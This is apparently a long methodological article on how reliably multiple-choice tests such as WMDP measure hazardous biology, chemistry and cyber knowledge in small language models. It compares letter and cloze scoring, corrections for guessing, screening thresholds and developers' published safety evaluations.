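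A tester can check binding with questions that need no knowledge, like the ones about Rupert or the white object. If a model reliably picks the right letter on those but still scores 25% on chemistry, ignorance is the better explanation for the low score. If it fails them too, its chemistry score is very weak evidence of how much chemistry it knows.

A longer test narrows the range of scores expected from guessing, but it doesn't help a model bind answers to letters. When Gu and colleagues pooled all 14,042 MMLU questions, Falcon-7B scored 27.7% by letter, slightly above the 24.3% to 25.7% expected from guessing on a test of that length. The same score on 408 chemistry questions would have been consistent with guessing. Falcon-7B's cloze score on the pooled MMLU questions was 41.9%, so the letter score was a clear sign of some knowledge but greatly understated what the cloze format found.

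Keeping the better of a model's scores on the two formats biases the result slightly upward. If the model's letter and cloze answers were independent blind guesses, its better score would average 25.7% on the biology questions and 26.2% on chemistry.

These calculations cover only the chance variation in one finished model's score. Retraining the model can shift the score more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained three copies of a model to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training data. The copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points. The sampling error of a 1,000-question test, by the paper's estimate, is about 3.4 points either way.

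The weakest copy also failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so part of its lower score may reflect formatting rather than ability. The figures may not carry over to small models, because the models in this study have 21 to 36 billion parameters, although they use only about four billion for any one token. The warning applies mainly to comparisons of training methods. If one filtered model scores three points below one unfiltered model, the filter may not have caused the difference.

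### Labels, order and wording

If a multiple-choice test measured only knowledge, a model would score the same whether the options had letters or numbers. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested this on 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered MMLU questions with options labelled by letters, digits or Roman numerals, and was told to reply with the label alone. A reply counted only if it matched the correct label exactly.

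| Instruction-tuned model | A, B, C, D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | I, II, III, IV | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 5.5% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 37.4 points |
| Llama 1B | 44.7% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 5.2 points |
| Qwen 3B | 13.1% | 62.7% | 21.3% | 49.6 points |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 64.4 points |
| Qwen 7B | 70.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% | 2.9 points |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9% | 79.6% | 78.7% | 1.2 points |
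| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 72.2 points |
| Qwen 72B | 80.0% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 7.8 points |

The average score across all 20 models was 63.1% with digits as answer labels, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Larger models' scores were not reliably more stable. Changing the labels moved the one-billion-parameter Llama's score by about five points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 72. The largest models answered only about 700 questions each, but the sampling error for that many questions is just a few points.

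A model that knew nothing but always wrote one of the four labels would score about 25%. Many of these scores are far lower, so ignorance can't explain them. Phi-3 3.8B scored almost zero with letters because it hardly ever wrote one. On MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the test, Lim and Lim found that an average of 99% of replies used an acceptable label with digits, but only 51% did with letters. Many models asked for a letter wrote a number instead.

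Models that followed the instruction scored about the same with either kind of label. Qwen 7B wrote an acceptable letter in 85% of its MMLU-Pro replies and scored 40.8% with letters and 41.0% with digits. The sweep therefore mostly measured whether models write what the tester asked for, more than whether they can link an answer to a label. Lim and Lim also ran compressed copies of every model, which may have made the problem worse.

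Giving the models three solved examples did not improve consistency by a statistically significant amount, and instruction tuning did not reliably improve it either. Lim and Lim compared five of the instruction-tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without solved examples. Tuning raised the average score in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the spread between label styles in only five.

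These results matter for versions of WMDP in which the model writes its own reply, such as the one in Inspect Evals. A model could choose the right option but be marked wrong for writing "2" instead of "B", and so score far below what it would get on the same questions if its probabilities for each letter were compared.

The order of the options matters only in the letter format, because cloze scoring scores each option separately. A tester can even out a model's preference for one label by rotating the options so that the correct answer appears once under each letter. Gu and colleagues considered this but decided that the small gain in reliability was not worth the extra computing. That reasoning is sound for comparing models on balanced benchmarks, but weaker for deciding whether a single model that scores near chance really knows nothing.

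Small changes to the prompt made little difference in Gu and colleagues' own checks. They changed the punctuation after the labels, replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer", added a blank line and swapped three of the five solved examples. For five base models on three benchmarks, the average score over the original and changed prompts stayed within 1.4 points of the original score. This stability comes partly from their rule of keeping the better format. For instance, Pythia-1B's scores in the check are cloze scores, so they don't show how its letter scores would have changed.

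In Gu and colleagues' trials on MMLU, asking models to reason before answering raised the scores of instruction-tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but tended to slightly lower those of base models such as Llama-3.1-8B. A test that requires a model to answer immediately with a letter may therefore understate what an instruction-tuned model can work out, though reasoning should help less on questions that only require recalling a fact.

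### Newer models and their preferred formats

Small models have become much better at answering by letter since the oldest models in the OLMES comparison came out. According to Gu and colleagues, HELM, an earlier large comparison, found only one model that could take full advantage of the format, and it had 52 billion parameters. When they extended their own list to 40 models, it included Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and scored 45.3% on MMLU by letter, its better format.

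*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on 22 base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. Without solved examples, the average score on MMLU was 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze. The smallest models followed the same pattern, with Qwen3-0.6B-Base scoring 62.8% on ARC-Challenge by letter and 33.7% by cloze.

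Lee and colleagues' cloze set-up exaggerates the gap. They gave the model only the question, without the word "Answer:", and divided each score by the number of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.9% on ARC-Challenge this way. Gu and colleagues got 57.1% from its close relative Llama3-8B by using five solved examples and a scoring rule suited to the benchmark. But a better set-up would have to raise Qwen3-0.6B-Base's cloze score by about 29 points to match its letter score, so the reversal is probably real.

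The old problem persists for some tasks and prompts. On HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.2% by letter and 78.5% by cloze. A much larger base model, Mistral-Small-24B, also scored 25.2% by letter. One solved example raised its score to 74.6%, and the instruction-tuned version scored 86.3% with no examples. The larger base model had apparently failed to interpret the original prompt, but a model that lacked the knowledge would have scored about the same.

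Solved examples can also lower a model's letter score. Llama-3.2-1B, a base model, scored 67.4% on ARC-Easy when answering by letter without examples, but 37.9% with ten. Its cloze score rose from 55.0% to 70.0% over the same range, so which format gave the higher score depended on the number of examples. The instruction-tuned version's letter score barely changed, from 75.3% without examples to 74.3% with ten. A single letter score is therefore a poor guide to what a very small base model knows, even when the score is well above chance.

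Lee and colleagues suggest that the best format varies from question to question, and that testing every question in one format underestimates models. They trained a classifier to choose the format for each question. Scores fell when it learned from human rules about which questions read like sentences to complete. On one science benchmark, they were about 17 points lower than with the better single format. Average scores rose by six to seven points on HellaSwag and two other tests that involve completing a text or plan when the classifier learned from records of which format had worked for the model.

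Those gains are hard to accept as hidden ability. Lee and colleagues describe the classifier as receiving the index of the answer along with the question and the options. If a model tends to favour option A in the letter format, a classifier given A as the correct answer may learn to choose that format for that question. Qwen3-0.6B's scores on WinoGrande, a test with two options, fit this explanation well. The model scored 49.8% by letter and 52.5% by cloze, but 81.2% when the classifier chose between the two formats.

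On the benchmarks closest to WMDP, there was little to gain from choosing the format question by question. On MMLU, doing so lowered the average score by 1.2 points compared with using the better format throughout, and only three of the 22 models did as well or better with it. When recent small models answer factual questions by letter, they seem to show most of what they can recognize.

### Whether practice uncovers hidden knowledge

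If an unfamiliar format hides knowledge, practice with that format should bring it out. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. They gave each version three wordings and counted it as solved if a model got at least two right.

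GLM4-9B solved 77% of the items in at least one format but only 12% in all four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 67% and 7%. Guessing inflates the higher figures, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the models know much that they show only in some formats. A blind guesser has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three true-or-false statements right, and a 16% chance of doing the same with three four-option questions. It would therefore "solve" about 58% of items in at least one format. Some of the questions have up to ten options, which brings the figure closer to 51%.

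GLM4-9B clearly did better when it had a list to choose from. It solved 48% of the multiple-choice versions, 25% of the fill-in-the-blank versions and 27% of the open questions. Luck and cues in the options may account for part of the difference, but these separate scores don't suggest that multiple choice was the obstacle.

When Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B further on multiple-choice questions alone, its multiple-choice score rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its score on open questions stayed at 26.6% and the share of items it solved in all four formats barely changed. Training on all four formats raised the open score to 34.2% and the share solved in every format to 20%. Since the test questions were not in the training set, the improvement suggests that the model already had some knowledge that it couldn't express in its own words.

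This supports the idea that format hides knowledge, but it applies to free answers as well as to multiple-choice letters. The benefit may also be specific to how Liu and colleagues wrote their questions. Training on all four formats raised the score on open questions by only about one point on BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of difficult tasks.

The most direct check for hazardous knowledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose 6.9-billion-parameter models could be expected to struggle to answer by letter. The models had no formal instruction tuning and share their architecture with Pythia, one of the families that scored at chance by letter in Gu and colleagues' comparison. They were trained on 550 billion tokens, not far beyond the point at which OLMo-7B-0424 began to use the letter format. If unfamiliarity with the format explained their low scores on WMDP's biology questions,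 filtering might have removed less knowledge than it seemed to.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 98,764 multiple-choice items, nearly three times as many examples as Castillo and colleagues used to teach binding. Scores on the robust subset of WMDP's biology questions rose by only about two points. That is roughly 17 more correct answers out of 868, little more than the standard error of a single score.

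The unfiltered model had scored 43.2% on the robust questions, so by the formula for binding, kb was about 24%. A two-point rise would bring kb to about 27%. If the practice had made binding perfect, the model would know 27% of the answers, and it would already have been binding about nine in ten of them before the extra training. In that case, it could not have known half the answers and failed to match most of them to the right letter.

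That inference depends on the practice having worked. The extra items might have left some binding errors in place. They might also have taught the models to exploit cues in the options, in which case even the two points would not be recovered knowledge. The check also covers only one family of models, which had already scored well above chance, so it offers no such assurance about a base model that scores 25%, like Falcon-7B, whose letter score missed most of what it could recognize.

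## The case for multiple choice as a screening test

Some testers accept that multiple-choice scores can overstate or understate a model's knowledge but still want to keep the format. They use the scores to decide which models need a slower and more expensive examination, much as a doctor uses a quick blood test to decide who needs a scan. A test used this way can be useful despite many faults, as long as it rarely misses a model that needs the fuller examination.

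Multiple choice is practical for screening because even a long test can take little computing. When a tester only compares the probabilities of four answer letters, the model processes each question once and writes nothing. That saving disappears if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of multiple choice with that of free answers graded by answer matching, which checks each reply against a reference answer. They ran 17 models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Free answers cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider and the grading added little.

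Converting a multiple-choice test to free answers also loses questions, because many are too vague to answer without their options or have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for these reasons, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. Multiple choice also needs no grader that might wrongly accept a vague reply. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest publishing both scores, so that a model that does well only on free answers attracts suspicion.

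A tester can also give a multiple-choice test to a base model, which can't hold a conversation. Refusals rarely affect the result. A model can't refuse when the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, and refusals were rare even when Meta had four models write their replies to WMDP for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. The highest rate was 1.72%, or seven of the 408 chemistry questions, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Answering all seven correctly would have raised its score by less than two percentage points. The same model refused 3% to 4% of Meta's private multiple-choice questions on biological agents but none of the questions on an open-ended test about laboratory protocols, so the topic may affect refusals as much as the format does.

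### The screening argument

Google states the assumption behind this use of multiple choice in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on a family of large models: the information in its questions is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. Li and colleagues reason the same way about WMDP. They think a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They suggest that a score above some threshold could trigger closer testing, for example by biosecurity experts, but they don't propose a threshold.

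The argument holds only if a model can't give dangerous help without the kind of knowledge tested, any model with that knowledge scores high, and someone examines every high scorer more closely. If all three conditions hold, the test catches every dangerous model, and shortcuts and lucky guesses only cause some unnecessary examinations.

The weak premise is that a model with the knowledge will score high. This is plausible because picking an answer from a list is usually easier than producing it, but only for a model that can handle the format. Falcon-7B's score when answering by letter didn't reflect most of what it could recognize, so a letter-format screen would have cleared it as lacking the knowledge. This failure is most common in base models, which can only take this kind of test, so their low scores are the hardest to trust.

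A made-up example shows how much this premise matters. Suppose 20 out of 100 small models could give dangerous help, and a test wrongly flags 30 of the 80 that could not. If the test catches 19 of the 20 dangerous models, it clears 51 models, of which one (2%) is dangerous. If it catches only 12, it clears 58, of which eight (14%) are dangerous. Both cases lead to 30 unnecessary examinations, but being cleared is much less reassuring in the second.

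The screen also has to clear some models, or it saves no work. On WMDP's biology questions, a threshold below 46% would flag even a model that only picked the longest option, and any threshold below 61% would flag all six published small models that O'Brien and colleagues tested. It may be right to examine every model more closely, but a developer could decide to do that without a screening test.

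### What a WMDP score leaves out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorized a fact may do as well on their benchmark's questions as one that understands it. They expect this to matter most in biology, because they drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Memorization is enough for a user who wants a single fact, but understanding matters more when the user has to adapt the fact to a new situation or find out why something went wrong.

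WMDP also doesn't test whether a model would give a user the information in a helpful and timely way. Li and colleagues think tests based on open-ended conversations may be more promising for this. They also warn that a low score after unlearning can create a false sense of safety, especially for models that anyone can download. The score describes the model the developer tested, but users can change a model after downloading it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, further training on cybersecurity texts restored the score of a seven-billion-parameter model after unlearning.

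Another objection is that a lack of equipment and materials, rather than a lack of knowledge, stops most people from making a biological weapon. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those barriers, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. If the objection is right, it makes a high score less alarming without making a low score less reassuring.

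Some WMDP questions may not measure hazardous knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) judged that 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions (16%, with a margin of sampling error of about six points either way) did not test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes a file's permissions, and another how to compress files.

These questions raise the score that a harmless model would get. Gemma 2 9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions. Suppose that it lost all its dangerous knowledge, guessed on those 108 questions and still got 58% of the 20 harmless ones right. Its expected score would be

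(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 = 30%.

A model with no dangerous knowledge would score 37% on the cybersecurity questions if it got all the harmless ones right, which is plausible because they are basic. A score in the thirties therefore does not prove that a model has dangerous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar decided for themselves which questions were dangerous, and the 37% figure suits their unlearning method, which lowered the model's score to that level. But file permissions and compression, which they classed as harmless, are clearly ordinary computing knowledge.

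The check covered only cybersecurity. In the first release of WMDP, Li and colleagues classed 130 of the 412 chemistry questions as general knowledge, meaning basic science about the materials, so the chemistry score may also reflect some harmless knowledge. Such errors raise scores, and it is safer for a screen to overestimate hazardous knowledge than to underestimate it.

### How developers use the scores

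Developers often compare a new model's score with those of existing models instead of setting a threshold. Before releasing Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, Meta compared it with three larger models that anyone could already download. The table shows the results on WMDP and two other biology tests from Meta's report. BioProtocol is Meta's private multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. In BioLP-Bench, models must find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and describe it in their own words.

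| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | BioProtocol (multiple choice) | BioLP-Bench (free answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 43.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 50.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 15.9% |

Meta concluded from these and other tests, including practical hacking exercises, that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available. The comparison supports the claim that a user would gain little by switching to the new model, but it takes the risk from existing models as given. The model's score of 78% was too high to support the stronger claim that it was ignorant of hazardous biology.

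Meta also took steps to avoid underestimating the model. It tried six system prompt options on a selection of the biology tests and used no system prompt because that worked best. When Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick put their multiple-choice answers in the wrong form, a second language model extracted the answers before scoring. This protects against the formatting failures that made some small models lose most of their points in Lim and Lim's experiments.

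Amazon also publishes WMDP scores. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports 84% on biology and 66% on chemistry, and describes gains of two and three points over an earlier model as "modest but reliable". But with 408 chemistry questions, three points is about one standard error of the difference between two independent scores. The uncertainty may be smaller because both models answered the same questions, but such a small gain is still weak evidence of greater knowledge. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports 71% on chemistry for a later model. Amazon used other tests alongside WMDP for both Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite.

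Google has published less about its models that are small enough to run on phones. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, describes a test using private multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a separate test on chemical hazards. It calls the models' knowledge "low" without giving a score, as *Gemma 2* (2024) did. O'Brien and colleagues found that Gemma-3 4B scored 61% on WMDP's biology questions. The two results don't contradict each other because the questions were different, but outsiders can't compare them without Google's score or its definition of "low".

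Two versions of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 meant to run on phones, E2B and E4B, scored 60.0% and 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, but the model card's benchmark table includes no test of hazardous knowledge. The safety results cover whether the models produce forbidden content, such as harassment or encouragement of suicide. According to the card, Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Google's Gemini models, so Google may have tested hazardous knowledge without publishing the results there.

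Google used another kind of screening for Gemma 3, based on the rule that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. This is reasonable when the larger model does well on ordinary multiple-choice tests but poorly on hazardous ones, because its low score is then unlikely to be a formatting failure. When the larger model scores high on the hazardous tests, the rule gives no information about how much the smaller one knows.

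### Whether comparisons survive without the options

Scores that are all too high can still support a sound comparison between models. The ranking of O'Brien and colleagues' seven small models did not change when WMDP's shortcut questions were left out. But the remaining questions still listed the correct answer among the options, so the result only shows that two recognition tests gave the same ranking.

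Removing the options changes rankings more. Chandak and colleagues tested models with and without the options on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions that have a single clear answer. Some rank changes were statistically significant. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another model's reasoning fell considerably in rank when they had to answer freely, while several commercial chat models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers optimize the commercial models for conversation, which would help with free answers. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20%.

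The size of the effect depends on the test. For models that answer questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared model rankings on three benchmarks with and without answer options. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. The researchers also showed each model its own free answer before it chose from the list. This raised most models' scores above their free-answer scores but didn't consistently restore the original ranking, so the options were still influencing the choice.

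Meta's results contain a similar reversal. Code World Model scored about five points below Qwen3-Coder on WMDP biology and seven points below it on the multiple-choice protocol test, but five points above it on BioLP-Bench. All three differences are too large to be explained by the report's margins of error. The tests contain different questions, so the format may not be the cause. But someone who saw only the multiple-choice results would have expected Qwen3-Coder to be better at finding mistakes in a protocol.

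None of these studies ranks small models on hazardous knowledge both with and without answer options. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions in both forms. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 31.3 points, and the smaller models scored closer to the larger ones on multiple choice than on free response. If the same is true of hazardous biology, a small model that scores slightly below a larger one on WMDP may be much further behind in what it can tell a user, and a developer who relied on the WMDP score would be too cautious.

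A comparison between models with different training could fail in the other direction. The medical study found that models with extra medical training relied more on the options than general models did. A general model might therefore score below a specialist one on a multiple-choice test but still give better answers to a user who doesn't supply options. A developer using the specialist as the baseline would then wrongly conclude that the general model adds nothing new.

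## Whether the gap between choosing and producing widens as models shrink

If small models lose more than large ones when the answer options are removed, a developer can't apply a gap measured on a large model to a small one. The medical study of exam questions suggests that they do, but the result depends on how one measures the loss.

Suppose that a large model and a small one answer 100 questions with four options each. The large model recognizes 80 answers, the small one recognizes 40, and both guess at random on the rest. On average, they score 85 and 55. The tester then removes the options, and each model fails to produce 20 of the answers it had recognized, so the scores fall to 60 and 20.

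In raw points, the small model loses more than the large one when it has to produce answers instead of choosing them (35 points against 25), and the large model's lead grows from 30 points to 40. After correction for guessing, both models lose 20 answers, and the large model leads by 40 points in both formats. But the large model can produce three-quarters of the answers it recognized, while the small one can produce only half. The gap therefore widens for the smaller model in raw points and as a share of known answers, but not in the number of answers lost after correction.

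The large model's raw lead grows when the options are removed because guessing helps weaker models more. The small model guessed at 60 questions and gained 15 points, while the large one guessed at 20 and gained 5. When models guess blindly, a four-option test shows only three-quarters of the difference in what they know. Removing the options reveals the full difference, even if every model also loses the same number of answers it knew.

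### Medical questions with and without options

The most direct test is Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large*, in which the same models answered the same questions as multiple choice and as free response. It tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing exam, 1,000 from Indian entrance exams and 303 practice cases, all with four options. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the models tested, compared each free answer with the reference answer. A veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning reviewed 50 of its judgments, agreed with 49 and rated the other borderline.

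Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 23.9 points, and MedGemma 4B, the smallest model, lost the most, 40.0 points. The larger model of each pair led by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them, and its lead grew in all six pairs. A paired t-test gave a p-value of .025, but six pairs is a small sample. A stricter adjustment for the number of tests in the study raises the p-value to .068, above the usual threshold of .05.

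"Smaller" here means only smaller than the other model in the pair. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 20B has 21 billion. The other four smaller models (Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and MedGemma 4B) have fewer than ten billion.

Nananukul and Kejriwal did not correct for guessing. The corrected leads and the shares in the table are new calculations from their published scores. The share kept is a model's free-answer score divided by its corrected multiple-choice score.

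| Smaller and larger model | Lead with options | Same lead, corrected | Lead without options | Share kept, smaller | Share kept, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 71% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 69% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 6.4 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 60% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 21.8 | 29.0 | 23.3 | 60% | 67% |
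| Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 12.3 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 65% | 71% |
| MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B | 7.3 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 54% | 60% |
| Average | 10.1 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 63% | 69% |

The correction for guessing raises the average lead from 10.1 points to 13.5 (10.1/0.75), almost exactly the lead without options, so guessing alone could account for the average widening. The same is true of the four pairs that include a model with fewer than ten billion parameters, where the larger model leads by 15.9 points after correction and 15.8 without options.

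Two of the larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, have undisclosed sizes, so Nananukul and Kejriwal also replaced them with open models of known size, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 35B. With these, the average lead is 11.1 points after correction and 10.9 without options.

After correction, the gap widens clearly only in the Qwen pair, where the smaller model may have done worse on free answers partly because it reasoned far less. That model, Qwen 3.5 9B, ran in its reasoning mode on the multiple-choice questions. It used about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, with the options but only about 530 without them. Its larger partner's use fell much less, from about 2,600 tokens to 2,000. Without the Qwen pair, the corrected lead averages 14.5 points and the lead without options averages 13.2.

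The two MedGemma models also used about one-ninth as many tokens per question without answer options as with them. Their shorter working, along with their medical training, may help explain why they lost more points than any other models.

### What the correction assumes

The corrected leads assume that models guess blindly, which is wrong when a model can rule out some options. If the larger models guessed right 40% of the time and the smaller ones only 25%, the lead in known answers would be about 9 points, and a lead of 13.4 points without options would be a real widening. If both groups guessed right 40% of the time, the lead in known answers would be about 17 points and would shrink without options. Guessing could therefore have caused the widening in the raw figures, but this arithmetic doesn't prove that it did.

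Nananukul and Kejriwal do discuss a related problem, the ceiling on multiple-choice scores. They report that the widening disappears on the odds scale, which compares right answers with wrong ones. Moving from 80% to 90% raises the odds of a right answer from 4 to 9, while moving from 45% to 55% raises them only from about 0.8 to 1.2. A ten-point lead is therefore larger on this scale between two high scores than between two middling ones. The odds scale does not correct for guessing, so their result is a separate reason to doubt the raw widening.

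The study also kept questions that nobody could answer properly without the options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a milk tooth. These questions lower every model's free-answer score and narrow the differences between models, so the larger models might lead by more than 13.4 points on a set without them.

### The share of answers that small models keep

The evidence that smaller models keep a smaller share of their score without answer options is more consistent. After correction, this was true in all six pairs. Both groups' corrected scores fell by about 25 points on average, but the smaller models started at 70% and the larger ones at 83%, so the drop was proportionally larger for the smaller models.

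A model may have learned some facts well enough to produce them and others only well enough to pick them from a list. If a weaker model has learned everything a little less firmly, it will be able to produce a smaller share of the facts it recognizes, so the gap can widen without any special weakness in small models. A large model with equally weak knowledge of a subject might do just as badly. MedGemma 27B kept 60% of its corrected score, less than Ministral 8B, so size alone does not determine the share a model keeps.

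The Indian entrance exam is the part of the study closest to WMDP's biology and chemistry questions because each item asks for a single fact. On these 1,000 questions, the larger models' average lead grew from 10.8 points to 11.8, less than the 14.3 points the correction for guessing would predict. The smaller models still kept a lower share of their corrected scores, 57% on average against 62%. For plain facts, the study provides no evidence that the lead grows by more than guessing would explain, but some evidence that small models keep a smaller share of their scores.

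The four models with fewer than ten billion parameters kept between 54% and 65% of their multiple-choice score across all the questions when the options were removed. If a small model scored 61% on a hazardous-knowledge test, or 48% after correcting for guessing, and kept the same share of its corrected score, it could produce between 26% and 31% of the answers without seeing the options. This estimate is rough because medical exams differ from hazardous-biology tests in difficulty, in how familiar the material is, and in how much the options give away.

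### WMDP questions in letter and cloze format

For hazardous biology itself, O'Brien and colleagues scored their seven small models in both the letter and cloze formats. They used OpenAI's o3 to find questions that make sense only beside their options and left out 197, so the cloze scores cover 1,076 of the 1,273 questions. They also adjusted the cloze scores for answer length. The last column below is another new calculation, the cloze score above chance divided by the letter score above chance.

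| Model | All questions, letter | Cloze | Drop in points | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 36.2% | 25 | 31% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 38.1% | 26 | 34% |
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.8% | 36.3% | 16 | 41% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 42.9% | 24 | 42% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 45.4% | 21 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 46.3% | 26 | 45% |
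| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 49.8% | 20 | 56% |

The raw drops show no trend with size. Gemma-3 4B lost 25 points, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with twice as many parameters, lost 26. The share of the score lost does differ, at 31% and 34% for the two Gemma models and 41% to 56% for the others. Both formats have a chance level of 25%, so guessing affects both scores in the same way and can't explain this difference.

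Leaving out 197 questions probably matters little. If a model scored ten points lower on those questions than on the rest, its letter score would be about 1.5 points higher on the remaining 1,076 than on the full set. Sampling error matters more. For Gemma-3 4B, the uncertainty in the cloze score alone means the share could be from about 23% to 39%. That range is clearly below Tulu-3 8B's share, but the difference from the unfiltered model's 41% could be due to chance.

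A larger problem is that both 4B models are from the Gemma family. They may do badly in cloze format because of how Google trained them, and with only one family we can't separate the effect of training from that of size. Training seems to matter among the larger models. Tulu-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are versions of the same base model with different further training, yet one kept 56% and the other 45%.

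Unlike leaving out the shortcut questions, using cloze scores changes the models' ranking. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by eight points in the letter format. In cloze, the two tied, and Tulu-3 8B overtook Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A developer using only letter scores would have thought that Gemma-3 4B knew more hazardous biology than the unfiltered model, which the cloze scores don't support.

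The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data have the same 6.9 billion parameters as the unfiltered one, which helps to separate the effect of size from that of knowledge. The strictly filtered model scored 39.9% on all the biology questions in the letter format, or about 20% after correction for guessing. In cloze format, the filtered models scored at about chance, so they kept almost none of their above-chance score, while the unfiltered model kept 41% of its own. A low share is therefore evidence of an effect of size only if the models compared have learned similar material.

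Cloze scoring is also a poor substitute for free recall, because it still supplies the candidate answers. But Lee and colleagues found that many recent models score lower in cloze format than when choosing by letter, even on ordinary subjects, so some of the drop may come from the scoring method. The share of answers these models could write themselves might be higher or lower than the table suggests.

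### Other tests in both formats

Among larger models, weaker ones don't always lose more accuracy when the answer options are removed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. In a matched comparison of 11 models, mean accuracy fell 15 points, from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell 14 points, from 91% to 77%.

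Correcting for guessing reverses the usual pattern, in which weaker models keep less of their score when the answer options are removed. The average multiple-choice score becomes 55%, four points above the average without options, and the best score becomes 88%, 11 points above the best without options. The average score without options is therefore about 93% of the corrected multiple-choice average, while the best is about 88% of the corrected best. This is an imperfect comparison of weak and strong models, because the best model may differ between formats and is also included in the average. Even so, the result counts against a general rule that weaker models keep less.

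*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free answers to news questions across several regions, using the most favourable of three graders for the free answers. As expected, the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, lost more raw points without the options (21.3 on average) than Gemini 3 Pro (11.0) or Gemini 3 Flash (11.3). However, the makers of these chatbots don't disclose their sizes, and a weaker model would lose more raw points anyway because more of its multiple-choice score comes from guessing. The gap also varied with language, and GPT-5's was 32 points on questions in Arabic.

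### Short factual answers at different sizes

Tests that ask for short free answers avoid the guessing problem because they offer no options, and they show that small models recall fewer facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured factual recall in 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that recall quality rose by about the same amount with each doubling of model size. Size accounted for about 79% of the variation. Llama models did better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse.

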